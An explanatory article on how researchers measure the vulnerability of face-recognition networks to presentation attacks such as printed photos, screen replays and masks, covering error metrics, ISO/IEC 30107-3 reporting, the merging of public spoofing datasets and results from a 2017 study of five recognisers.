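# Measuring how vulnerable deep face recognition is to presentation attacks on merged spoofing datasets

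## What is measured when a face-recognition system is attacked

In a presentation attack, also called spoofing, someone shows a face-recognition system's camera a photo, a screen or a mask to interfere with recognition, usually so that the system mistakes one person for another. The attacker needs no access to the system's software or stored data. To measure how vulnerable a system is, researchers record attacks, feed the recordings to the system and count how many it accepts. Public collections of such recordings are small, often with a few dozen people in each, so researchers merge several into one benchmark and report a single percentage for the whole. What that percentage means depends on which component they tested, what they counted as an error and where they set the threshold for acceptance.

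### From enrolment to decision

Face recognition covers two tasks. In identification, a system searches a gallery of people for the face in front of the camera. In verification, the user claims an identity, for instance by picking up a locked phone, and the system checks that claim. Vulnerability measurements usually concern verification.

Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, in *Deeply Vulnerable*, describe the steps for several recognition networks. Software first locates the face and the centres of the eyes, then turns and scales the image until the line between the eyes is horizontal and has a fixed length, and crops away the rest. A neural network, the recogniser, converts the cropped image into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries for VGG-Face, a widely used network from Oxford University, and only 128 for the newer FaceNet model that they also tested.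 At enrolment the system stores the vectors of one or more images of a person as templates. When somebody later claims to be that person, the network converts the new image in the same way, and the system computes the cosine similarity between the new vector A and a stored vector B:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and ‖A‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …. The similarity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. For example, with two entries instead of 4,096, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5 and the sum of their products is 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. When a person has several templates, Mohammadi and colleagues average the similarities. The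 system accepts scores at or above a preset threshold and rejects lower ones.

### Genuine users, impostors and attacks

Suppose Anna has enrolled her face in the system that unlocks an office door. If she claims to be Anna and shows her face, she is a genuine user. If Ben claims to be Anna but shows his own face, he is a zero-effort impostor, because he does nothing to resemble her. If he instead holds a printed photo of her up to the camera, he is carrying out a presentation attack. The door should open only in the first case.

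The first two cases are bona fide presentations, in which a real person stands in front of the camera with no attack material. In the second case, Ben's claim is false but his face is real, so catching him requires comparing faces.

Researchers can test zero-effort impostors without staging them, by comparing each recording of a genuine user with the templates of the other enrolled people. They compare an attack recording only with the templates of the person it imitates, because a photo of Anna failing to match Carl is no evidence of security.

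*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common attacks into photos, videos and masks. Unlike photos, videos show blinking and other movement. Masks add the shape of the face, though good ones take far more effort to make. Make-up and face-swapping software fit less neatly into these categories.

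### Why a good photo gets a high score

A network that can tell thousands of people apart can still accept a face printed on a sheet of paper. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues point out that many unprotected systems fail against attacks that an ordinary person would notice at once. This weakness comes from how the networks are trained. Developers typically train a recognition network on photos labelled with names and correct it whenever it assigns a photo to the wrong name. Photos of the same person differ in lighting, sharpness, viewpoint and camera. These differences don't help the network find the right name, so training pushes it towards vectors that they barely affect.

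A photo of a printed photo differs from a direct photo in much the same ways: the colours shift a little, fine detail is lost, and the light falls differently. A network that has learned to discount such changes treats the print as another picture of Anna taken under slightly poor conditions, and gives it a high score. In a narrow sense the score is correct, since the picture does show Anna. No training image was labelled "attack", so the network never learned to give attacks lower scores.

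If this explanation is right, better recognisers should be easier to fool, and there is some evidence for that. TABULA RASA, a European research project, found that systems with higher recognition accuracy tended to be more vulnerable. Mohammadi and colleagues found that networks accepted most attacks in their tests, and concluded that networks compensate for the difference between a live face and a copy and score the two alike. These findings concern only scores, so the vectors may still hold some trace of the paper or the screen that another classifier could use. The explanation also doesn't cover every attack, since a crude mask may not look enough like its target.

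### Two systems with different errors

Designers therefore usually add a second classifier, the liveness detector, that only separates bona fide presentations from attacks. This task is also called presentation attack detection (PAD) or face anti-spoofing. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues reserve "liveness detection" for methods that look for signs of a living body, such as involuntary reactions, but many authors use the three terms interchangeably.

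The recogniser checks whose face is shown, while the liveness detector checks whether a real face is present. Even a perfect recogniser might well accept Ben's photo of Anna. A perfect liveness detector would reject the photo, but it would pass Ben whenever he showed his own face. If a system uses both components, an attack has to get past both. A claim that "the attack succeeded in 40% of cases" is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which components the researchers had switched on.

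The counts below are invented, and every commonly used rate can be calculated from them. The 1,000 zero-effort comparisons come from comparing each of the 200 genuine recordings with five other people. They add no new recordings, so the liveness detector has no separate count for them.

| Presentation | Number | Recogniser accepts, threshold 0.40 | Recogniser accepts, threshold 0.50 | Recogniser accepts, threshold 0.60 | Liveness detector passes |
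|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 200 | 198 | 196 | 190 | 190 |
| Zero-effort impostors | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2 | – |
| Printed photos | 100 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 2 |
| Screen replays | 100 | 92 | 80 | 62 | 6 |
| Silicone masks | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Two rates describe the recogniser in ordinary use, without any attacks:

False match rate: FMR = accepted zero-effort impostors / all zero-effort impostors

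False non-match rate: FNMR = rejected genuine users / all genuine users

At a threshold of 0.50, FMR is 20/1,000 = 2% and FNMR is 4/200 = 2%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 reduces FMR to 0.2% but increases FNMR to 5%, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal, here 2% at 0.50. With real data the two rates are seldom exactly equal at any threshold, so researchers use the threshold where they are closest. The half total error rate, HTER = (FMR + FNMR) / 2, is the average of the two rates. It is 2% at 0.50 and 2.6% at 0.60.

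Vulnerability has its own measure, the impostor attack presentation match rate:

IAPMR = attacks that the recogniser accepts as the imitated person / all attacks

At a threshold of 0.50, the IAPMR is 90% for printed photos, 80% for screen replays and 40% for silicone masks. For all attacks together it is 190/250 = 76%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 lowers the joint figure to 60% with the same recogniser and attacks, so an IAPMR is hard to interpret without its threshold. A recogniser with an EER of 2% can still accept about three in four attacks, because zero-effort impostors and attacks are separate populations and a low error rate on zero-effort impostors does not predict the error rate on attacks.

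The liveness detector has a corresponding pair, the attack presentation classification error rate and the bona fide presentation classification error rate:

APCER = attacks of one type passed as bona fide / all attacks of that type

BPCER = bona fide presentations rejected as attacks / all bona fide presentations

BPCER is 10/200 = 5%. APCER is 2% for printed photos, 6% for screen replays and 40% for silicone masks. Research papers commonly combine these error rates in one of two averages. HTER, which researchers also use for liveness detectors, pools all the attacks. Of the 250 attacks, 28 get through, or 11.2%, and averaging this with BPCER gives 8.1%. The average classification error rate (ACER) uses only the worst attack type, so it is (40% + 5%) / 2 = 22.5%. Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the fifty masks. Without them, HTER would be 4.5% and ACER 5.5%. A liveness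 detector also has a threshold, and its EER threshold is the point at which the share of attacks passed equals the share of bona fide presentations rejected.

The table does not give the success rate against both systems together, and that rate cannot be calculated from the table's figures. Twenty masks fool the recogniser at 0.50 and twenty fool the liveness detector, but these may be the same masks or entirely different ones, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

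### The names and the reporting rule in ISO/IEC 30107-3

Most of this vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), replaced the first edition of 2017. APCER and BPCER kept their names, but IAPMR became IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. The foreword does not list the new name among the main changes, but documents based on the standard use it. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure log-in, changed the term in the revision history of its test requirements. One entry for October 2017 has "IAPMR" in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) and "IAPAR" in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

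The change from "match" to "accept" makes some difference to the meaning. ISO/IEC define IAPAR for a full system, where "accept" is the outcome of the whole transaction, including any liveness detector, while "match" describes only the comparison result. The older name is arguably still more exact for a study that runs attacks through a bare recogniser, and much of the literature uses it.

The 2023 edition also introduces a combined rate, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). It is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate, the full-system counterpart of FNMR, at one threshold. RIAPAR exposes systems that achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting many genuine users. In an example from the Czech adoption of the standard, ISO/IEC (2024), a system with a very strict threshold has an IAPAR of 0% but rejects 65% of its genuine users. With a sensible threshold, it rejects 1% of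 genuine users and accepts 41% of attacks. RIAPAR is 65% in the first case and 42% in the second, so the very strict threshold rates worse despite its lower IAPAR.

The ISO/IEC standard requires evaluators to report APCER and IAPAR separately for each "presentation attack instrument species", a class of artefacts that are made the same way but imitate different people. To summarise how well a liveness detector performs against attackers of a given skill, evaluators should use the species with the highest APCER. They may also report a single figure, BPCER at a fixed APCER. An average of APCER and BPCER does not conform to the standard, which gives the half total error rate as an example. The same objection applies to ACER.

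An example in the introduction to ISO/IEC supports reporting separate rates for each species of attack. Two systems each face ten species, with 100 presentations. The first detects 90% of the attacks overall, but it detects nine species perfectly and misses the tenth every time. The second detects 85% of each species. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past the first system every time, so the second system is better unless something prevents attackers from using that species. The average rates are not enough to choose between the systems because they don't show this weakness.

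The worst-case rule assumes that attackers pick the best method within their means. ISO/IEC concede that attackers who know less, or who choose whatever is easiest to make, would succeed less often than the worst-case figure suggests. Overestimating the risk in this way is reasonable for a security decision. But the rule gives a lot of weight to small groups. The 40% for silicone masks in the table above is based on fifty presentations, and if those came from only three or four masks, one unusually good mask could account for most of the successes.

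Research datasets label their attacks coarsely, as "print" or "replay", but a species, as the standard defines it, has one production method. Prints on glossy paper and prints on matte paper would probably be two species. Pooling "printed photos" from several sources and reporting one APCER for them therefore averages over differences that the standard is meant to keep visible.

### Why the threshold comes from other people's data

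All of these rates depend on a threshold. If researchers choose it on the same recordings they use to report errors, the system will look more accurate than it is. Suppose that four genuine users score 0.62, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.85, and four zero-effort impostors score 0.12, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.48. Any threshold between 0.48 and 0.62 separates the two groups without error, so 0.55 seems reasonable. Four new genuine users then score 0.53, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.81, and the system rejects the first of them. The true error rate was above zero all along, but the first eight scores didn't show it because the threshold had been chosen to fit them.

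Researchers therefore divide the people in a dataset into non-overlapping groups. Mohammadi and colleagues enrol the people in the development set, compute the scores of genuine users and zero-effort impostors, and use those scores to pick either the EER threshold or the one that gives a fixed FMR, such as 0.1%. They then keep that threshold fixed, enrol the people in the evaluation set, and report FMR, FNMR and IAPMR for them. They don't use attacks to choose the recogniser's threshold, just as an operator would tune a system for its everyday users if it had not yet faced an attack.

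The two sets need to contain different people, not just different recordings, because scores depend heavily on the person. Some faces resemble many others, and some people's appearance changes more from day to day. A threshold tuned on one group of people suits that group but may not suit others. The risk is greater for a liveness detector, which also needs a training set, because it may learn to associate attacks with particular faces or rooms that happen to appear with them in the training recordings.

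Small development sets limit which thresholds researchers can set this way. An FMR of 0.1% means one false match in a thousand comparisons, so with fewer than a thousand, the threshold is largely guesswork. Comparisons that reuse the same few dozen people also carry less information than the same number of comparisons among many different people.

Using different people in the development and evaluation sets removes only one source of overly optimistic error estimates, because the two sets of a single dataset normally share their cameras, printers and screens. A low error on the evaluation set is therefore evidence about attacks on new people with familiar equipment. ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another.

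## Merging several attack datasets into one

Researchers building a merged benchmark commonly choose from the nine datasets below. CelebA-Spoof consists of still images, and the other eight consist of short videos.

| Dataset | Year | People | Bona fide / attack samples | Attacks per bona fide sample | Cameras | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY-ATTACK | 2012 | 50 | 200 / 1,000 | 5.0 | One laptop webcam | Printed photos, phone and tablet screens |
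| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | 150 / 450 | 3.0 | Three, of low, normal and high quality | Warped photos, cut photos, screen replays |
| 3DMAD | 2013 | 17 | 170 / 85 | 0.5 | Kinect (colour and depth) | Hard-resin masks |
| MSU-MFSD | 2014 | 35 | 70 / 210 | 3.0 | Laptop and phone | Printed photos, screen replays |
| REPLAY-MOBILE | 2016 | 40 | 390 / 640 | 1.6 | Phone and tablet | Printed photos, screen replays |
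| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 1,980 / 3,960 | 2.0 | Six phones | Printed photos, screen replays |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | 1,320 / 3,300 | 2.5 | Two | Printed photos, screen replays |
| CSMAD | 2018 | 14 | 87 / 159 | 1.8 | Colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal | Silicone masks |
| CelebA-Spoof | 2020 | 10,177 | 202,599 / 422,938 | 2.1 | Ten devices for the attacks | Printed photos, cut paper, screen replays, paper masks |

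The figures for REPLAY-MOBILE come from an overview of 13 datasets in *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo and colleagues, 2019). Most of the other figures come from Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues or the appendix of *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025).

No single dataset represents the whole problem. REPLAY-ATTACK has one camera and no masks, 3DMAD has masks but only 17 people, and OULU-NPU contains only phone recordings. The silicone masks in CSMAD imitate six people. CelebA-Spoof has about 200 times as many people as REPLAY-ATTACK, but its bona fide images are web photos of celebrities, whereas a real system records people in front of its own camera. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues attribute the small size of most datasets partly to data protection law, which limits sharing and has forced most laboratories to record their own. Newer datasets tend to have more people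 and more attack types, according to the survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022).

Mask attacks remain scarce even after the datasets are merged. The eight video datasets together contain 9,804 attacks and at most 426 people, but only 244 of the attacks (2.5%) use masks.

### Checking the counts

Published descriptions of the same dataset often disagree, so it is worth counting the files before merging. Multiplication catches many of the errors. For example, SiW has 8 bona fide and 20 attack videos for each of its 165 people, according to *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection* (2020), which makes 1,320 bona fide and 3,300 attack videos. Costa-Pazo and colleagues give 330 attacks, probably because they dropped a zero.

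*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists MSU-MFSD as having 440 videos from 35 people. Each person has one bona fide video and three attack videos from each of two cameras, so 35 people make 280 videos, and 440 would take 55 people. The larger number probably describes the original collection, of which the creators released only a part. *Face Presentation Attack Detection by Excavating Causal Clues and Adapting Embedding Statistics* (2023) lists REPLAY-ATTACK as having 300 videos, a quarter of the usual number.

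*Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* lists 720 bona fide and 2,880 attack videos for OULU-NPU, but still gives the number of people as 55. Each person should have 72 attack videos (six phones × three sessions × four attack instruments), so 2,880 videos correspond to 40 people. The video counts probably leave out the 15 people in the official development set.

CelebA-Spoof has 625,537 images, but sources disagree on how many are attacks. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues give the figures in the table, while *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* gives 156,384 bona fide images and 469,153 attacks. Neither pair looks like a real count. The table's bona fide figure, 202,599, is the size of the whole CelebA photo collection, from which the bona fide images were taken. The count should be lower, because the creators checked those photos by hand to remove posters, advertisements and drawings, as *Review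 of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) describes. The other pair is one quarter and three quarters of the total, rounded to the nearest image. Depending on the source, the dataset has either 2.1 or 3 attacks per bona fide image.

### From separate datasets to one pool

Licences are the first consideration because they determine what the merged dataset can contain. Many permit research but not redistribution, so a team may have to publish file lists, labels and code, and let others request the recordings themselves. Source datasets can also become unavailable, as happened temporarily with SiW-M, which supplies all the physical attacks in GrandFake, a merged benchmark from *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (2021). The creators of SiW-M prepared a second version to replace it, so anyone who rebuilds GrandFake may get different recordings.

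The merged dataset then needs a common set of attack labels. *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* reduces the labels of twelve datasets to print, replay, mask and mannequin. "Mask" includes make-up and partial coverings as well as plaster and silicone masks, so a high error rate for this label could come mostly from make-up. Keeping each dataset's original labels alongside the common ones lets researchers check this.

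Cropping and frame sampling also have to match. GrandFake's creators align each face and resize the image to 160 × 160 pixels, while Costa-Pazo and colleagues use 64 × 64. Shrinking a face from several hundred pixels wide to 64 destroys much of the fine detail, such as paper grain and screen patterns. The margin matters too, since a wide crop may include the edge of the paper or phone. *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* keeps every fifth frame, which produces 2.2 million faces but gives long videos more weight than short ones. Taking the same number of frames from every video avoids this.

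Next, all of a person's videos must stay in the same split. If a researcher instead assigned SiW's videos at random, 80% to training and 20% to evaluation, nearly everyone would appear in both. Each person has 28 videos, and the chance that all 28 land in training is 0.8²⁸, or about 0.2%, so on average fewer than one of the 165 people would appear in only one split. The evaluation would then show how well a liveness detector handles new videos of people already in its training data. Mask attacks need extra care because they involve both the person the mask imitates and the person wearing it.

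Testing a recogniser also requires the identity of each attack's target and separate bona fide recordings of that person for enrolment. REPLAY-ATTACK includes 100 such recordings, which is why it is sometimes described as having 1,300 videos. A dataset without target identities can still be used to test a liveness detector, but not to calculate an IAPMR.

The last step merges the development sets into one set and the evaluation sets into another. CASIA-FASD has 20 people for training and 30 for testing but no development set, so one has to be taken from the 20 training subjects. The merged sets can also differ in composition. In GrandFake, the validation set, which serves as a development set, has 80 samples of every attack type, while the test set has 65,605 fully synthetic faces and only 765 paper masks. LFW, a collection of web photos, provides 9,164 bona fide test images but none for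 validation. A threshold chosen on this validation set is therefore fitted to a different mix of images from the one used to report errors.

### GRAD-GPAD, a pool with categories

Costa-Pazo and colleagues integrated ten of their 13 datasets into a framework called GRAD-GPAD (Generalization Representation over Aggregated Datasets for Generalized Presentation Attack Detection). They re-split datasets by user where necessary and labelled the samples by attack type, capture device, lighting and face resolution.

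Several categories have numerical limits. Cut-offs at 600 and 1,000 dots per inch divide printed photos into three quality levels, and cut-offs at 480 and 1,080 pixels do the same for screens. The limits for face resolution are 120 and 240 pixels between the eyes. Recordings with undocumented lighting get a "no info" label.

Researchers can use these labels to filter the pool into protocols, which specify the samples for training, development and testing. For example, to test whether a liveness detector works on distant faces, a researcher could train it on faces with more than 240 pixels between the eyes and test it on faces with fewer than 120. Costa-Pazo and colleagues propose one protocol for face resolution and another for difficult operating conditions. Such comparisons are hard to make with separate datasets because their samples are labelled in different ways.

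The categories still overlap heavily with the source datasets. REPLAY-ATTACK's frames measure only 320 × 240 pixels, too small to fit a whole face with 120 pixels between the eyes, so every full face from that dataset counts as small. Of the nine datasets above, only CSMAD contains silicone masks. Filtering for small faces or silicone masks therefore also selects particular cameras, rooms and people, any of which could cause an increase in errors. The numerical limits are also somewhat arbitrary. Prints at 590 and 610 dots per inch fall into different categories, though a camera would hardly capture the difference.

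Costa-Pazo, Pérez-Cabo and colleagues (2021) introduced finer categories of attacks in a second version, described in *Face presentation attack detection. A comprehensive evaluation of the generalisation problem*. They invite users to add datasets and categories to its open software package, *gradgpad*, available on PyPI.

### Missing labels, wrong labels and repeated people

Converting datasets to a common scheme cannot add information that was never recorded. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) reports that most public attack datasets lack demographic labels, and describes a fairness study that combined six of nine popular datasets to get around this. Without such labels, a pooled error rate may hide large differences between groups of users.

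Some of the existing labels are wrong. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Face Anti-Spoofing with Dual Probabilistic Modeling*, call noisy data and inaccurate labels a severe problem in CelebA-Spoof, and give the example of a tablet attack labelled "live". They also found images whose attack type is hard to determine, because a close-up of a screen may not show whether it belongs to a phone, a tablet or a computer. Mislabelling attacks as live directly affects APCER and BPCER, while uncertainty about the attack type mainly affects comparisons between types.

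Identity labels have errors too. Varkarakis and Corcoran (2020), in *Dataset Cleaning*, used face recognition to look for CelebA images labelled as the wrong person, and published a list of those they found. CelebA-Spoof takes its people and bona fide images from CelebA, so it may well have inherited some of these errors. If it has, a split with no shared labels can still place the same person on both sides. In a recognition test, the system may also compare an attack with the wrong person's template and correctly reject it, which lowers the IAPMR even though the system is no better at resisting attacks.

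REPLAY-ATTACK is the clearest case of repeated material because it contains the earlier PRINT-ATTACK and PHOTO-ATTACK datasets. Anyone who merges all three counts some recordings twice, and may train on a video that also appears in the evaluation set. GrandFake's creators removed 84 people from CASIA-WebFace, a set of web photos, because they were also in LFW, another of GrandFake's sources.

The same people can also appear in both a pool and the recogniser's training data. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) examines this overlap between LFW and MS1MV2, a large training set. Its manual review also found people in MS1MV2 whose images were spread over several identity folders. Networks trained on celebrity photos could have been trained on images of many of the people in CelebA-Spoof, so that dataset may not represent ordinary users well.

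Face recognition can help find people who appear more than once. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) describes a method that averages the vectors of each person's images, searches for pairs of people with similar averages, and compares the individual images in each pair. The researchers inspected a random sample of the results by hand. For an attack pool, it would make sense to run this search on bona fide recordings first, since a good photo attack is supposed to match its target. A person would still need to check close relatives and lookalikes.

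Cleaning can go too far, however. Zhang and colleagues found that extremely poor images, such as heavily obscured faces, account for a large share of a liveness detector's errors. Suppose a set of 100 bona fide images includes 10 blurred ones, and a detector rejects 6 of the blurred images and 4 of the others. Removing the blurred images reduces BPCER from 10% to 4.4% (4 of 90) without any change to the detector. Some filtering is unavoidable, because software cannot crop a face it cannot find. But a deployed system has to deal with blurred images, so researchers should report how many samples of each kind they removed.

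The ratio of attacks to bona fide samples also varies tenfold across the datasets in the table above, from 0.5 in 3DMAD to 5 in REPLAY-ATTACK. A liveness detector that learns to recognise the source dataset can exploit this difference without learning anything about attacks.

### Merged benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Some of the oldest datasets are still in use. In *DINO-VPT*, Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues (2026) test a liveness detector on MICO, whose name combines the initials of MSU-MFSD, Idiap's REPLAY-ATTACK, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. Together, these four datasets contain at most 190 people, and their attacks are all printed photos or screen replays from 2017 or earlier, so a good result on MICO is not evidence of protection against masks. *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* trains on CelebA-Spoof and tests on eleven other datasets, several of which include masks.

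Many newer benchmarks add digital forgeries, such as face swaps, fully synthetic faces and adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to mislead a neural network). A digital forgery becomes a presentation attack only if somebody shows it to a camera, for instance on a screen; otherwise the attacker has to get the file into the system another way. Digital forgeries are much cheaper to produce in bulk than masks, and they dominate the three benchmarks below. The counts for GrandFake are numbers of images.

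| Benchmark | Bona fide | Physical attacks | Digital attacks | Digital share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrandFake (2021) | 341,738 | 128,112 | 319,562 | 71% |
| UniAttackData (2024) | 1,800 | 5,400 | 21,506 | 80% |
| UniAttackData+ (2025) | 18,250 | 55,950 | 623,147 | 92% |

Physical attacks (photos, screens and masks) make up 8% of the attacks in UniAttackData+, so a detector that missed all of them but caught every digital forgery would still detect 92% of the attacks. In GrandFake's test set, they make up only 16% of attacks, a smaller share than fully synthetic faces alone.

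Liu and colleagues, who created UniAttackData+, criticise GrandFake and a similar benchmark, JFSFDB, for simply mixing existing datasets. They argue that the resulting differences in style, background and identity make detectors hard to evaluate. UniAttackData+ instead applies 54 attack methods to the same 2,875 people, so a detector gains little from memorising faces. *SUEDE* (2025) still uses JFSFDB, which combines six physical-attack datasets, including SiW, 3DMAD and MSU-MFSD, with three face-forgery datasets.

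According to *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024), the earlier UniAttackData adds 12 digital attacks to a single existing dataset, CASIA-SURF CeFA. Its physical attacks are limited to two kinds of print and one kind of replay. Using the same people throughout makes attack types easier to compare, but a single parent dataset offers less variety in cameras and materials than a merge of many.

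Benchmarks also build on one another. *UniShield* (2026) introduces FAKG-QA, which extends UniAttackData and also draws on CASIA-SURF and CeFA. Since UniAttackData comes from CeFA, the same people could appear twice in FAKG-QA unless its creators matched identities across the sources. Results reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable either, since a paper may use only a subset. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) uses 26,911 samples from UniAttackData+, a small part of the full dataset.

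Large datasets can still have labelling problems. MS-UFAD has 795,000 videos and 60,000 images covering 52 attack methods, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-MFAD*, report numerous errors in its text descriptions and a lack of mask attacks. Most of these researchers work at Mashang Consumer Finance, after which MS-UFAD is named. For their benchmark, they annotated 1,000 samples in each of 16 attack categories and had two people verify the annotations. Using equal numbers keeps any one category from dominating the pooled figure, although real attackers are unlikely to use all 16 equally often.

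## Attacking recognition networks on single and merged datasets

In 2017, Mohammadi and colleagues ran the first large test of how recognition networks respond to presentation attacks. Most earlier studies had attacked recognisers that used hand-designed image features. The one study they knew of that included a neural network had used only morphed photos, which blend two people's faces. Mohammadi's team attacked five recognisers with the recordings in REPLAY-ATTACK, MSU-MFSD and REPLAY-MOBILE, first separately and then merged. They used no liveness detector, so the results describe the recognisers alone.

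### The five recognisers

Three of the five, VGG-Face, LightCNN and FaceNet, are neural networks that anyone could download already trained. VGG-Face has almost 135 million parameters, and LightCNN has about 12 million. The FaceNet model is an open re-creation by David Sandberg, because the original creators had released neither their network nor their training data. All three had scored about 99% on LFW, a collection of web photos then commonly used to compare recognisers. The fourth, ROC-SDK, is a commercial product from Rank One Computing, which keeps its method secret.

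The fifth, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), represents the generation before neural networks. It cuts a small grey image of the face into overlapping blocks of 12 × 12 pixels and summarises the pattern in each block with a few numbers. A statistical model, learned from many photos, describes how such blocks look in faces generally. Joining the averages in this model end to end gives one long vector, m. For photo j of person i, ISV assumes that the corresponding vector is

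μᵢⱼ = m + Uxᵢⱼ + Dzᵢ

Uxᵢⱼ is the shift caused by session conditions, such as lighting or pose, and Dzᵢ is the shift caused by the person. At enrolment, ISV estimates both shifts, discards Uxᵢⱼ and stores m + Dzᵢ. A new image gets a high score if it is much more probable under the stored model than under the general one.

ISV and the networks thus both learn to discount differences between recordings of one person, but from very different amounts of data. The researchers trained ISV on 7,881 images of 37 men from MOBIO, a set of phone videos recorded in 2010, whereas VGG-Face had learned from 2.6 million images.

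### Setting the thresholds and presenting the attacks

For each dataset, Mohammadi and colleagues used the bona fide scores of the development set to choose two thresholds, one at the EER and one at an FMR of 0.1%, and tested both on the people in the evaluation set.

| Dataset | People, development | People, evaluation | Bona fide samples, evaluation | Attack samples, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
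| REPLAY-ATTACK | 15 | 20 | 120 | 400 |
| MSU-MFSD | 10 | 15 | 300 | 900 |
| REPLAY-MOBILE | 16 | 12 | 1,580 | 1,920 |
| Merged | 41 | 47 | 2,000 | 3,220 |

The bona fide counts include the samples used for enrolment. Many samples are frames from the same video, so the 3,220 attack samples come from far fewer separate attacks.

The researchers used the joint development set to choose new thresholds for the merged dataset, so a merged figure can lie outside the range of the other three and is not simply their average.

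MSU-MFSD has no protocol for testing recognition, so the researchers devised their own. They enrolled each person from the laptop video and used the phone video for genuine comparisons. The attack videos come from both cameras, so many attacks share a camera with the enrolment images, while no genuine sample does. This probably favours the attacks. At the EER threshold, ISV accepted 90.8% of the attacks in MSU-MFSD but only 87.3% of the genuine samples.

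### How many attacks the recognisers accepted

The table gives the IAPMR in per cent for each recogniser and dataset.

| Recogniser | Threshold | REPLAY-ATTACK | MSU-MFSD | REPLAY-MOBILE | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | EER | 98.2 | 92.4 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG-Face | FMR 0.1% | 99.8 | 93.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| LightCNN | EER | 95.0 | 93.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| LightCNN | FMR 0.1% | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
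| FaceNet | EER | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| FaceNet | FMR 0.1% | 99.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| ROC-SDK | EER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| ROC-SDK | FMR 0.1% | 87.0 | 77.3 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| ISV | EER | 92.2 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| ISV | FMR 0.1% | 82.0 | 95.0 | 14.8 | 36.1 |

At the EER threshold, all three networks accepted at least 83.3% of attacks on every dataset, with the lowest rate coming from ROC-SDK on MSU-MFSD. The attacks used ordinary photos and screens, including the screen of a 2009 phone.

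In several rows, the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% lets more attacks through than the EER threshold does, although it sounds stricter. LightCNN's IAPMR on MSU-MFSD, for example, rises from 93.4% to 99.9%. This can happen when a recogniser separates genuine users and impostors almost perfectly. Suppose that every impostor in the development set scores below 0.3 and every genuine user above 0.6. Any threshold in between has an EER of zero, so 0.45 would be a natural choice. To reach an FMR of 0.1%, the threshold has to drop just below 0.3, where it starts to admit impostors. An attack with a score of 0.4 then gets through, though a threshold of 0.45 would have rejected it.

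### Why the threshold offers little protection

Mohammadi and colleagues also plotted the scores of genuine users, zero-effort impostors and attacks in the merged dataset. The networks gave impostors low scores, well below those of genuine users, but the attacks' scores largely overlapped with the genuine users' scores. A threshold high enough to stop most attacks would therefore also reject most genuine users.

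The acceptance rates for the merged dataset show how close the scores of attacks and genuine users are. If the two groups scored exactly alike, the last two columns would be identical.

| Recogniser | Threshold | Impostors accepted (FMR), % | Genuine users accepted (100 − FNMR), % | Attacks accepted (IAPMR), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | EER | 0.3 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG-Face | FMR 0.1% | 0.0 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
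| LightCNN | EER | 1.0 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| LightCNN | FMR 0.1% | 0.5 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| FaceNet | EER | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| FaceNet | FMR 0.1% | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| ROC-SDK | EER | 5.0 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| ROC-SDK | FMR 0.1% | 0.1 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| ISV | EER | 9.9 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| ISV | FMR 0.1% | 0.5 | 55.0 | 36.1 |

LightCNN and FaceNet accepted attacks slightly more often than they accepted genuine users. This can happen because an attack may copy a sharp, well-lit, frontal photo, while a genuine user sometimes turns away or stands in shadow.

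ISV's 14.8% on REPLAY-MOBILE is by far the lowest IAPMR in the study, but it is weak evidence that the older method resists attacks well, because at the same threshold ISV also rejected about half of all genuine attempts (an FNMR of 50.1%). The researchers point out that nobody could use such a system in practice. At the EER threshold, ISV's FNMR on the same recordings was 5.5% and its IAPMR 92.0%.

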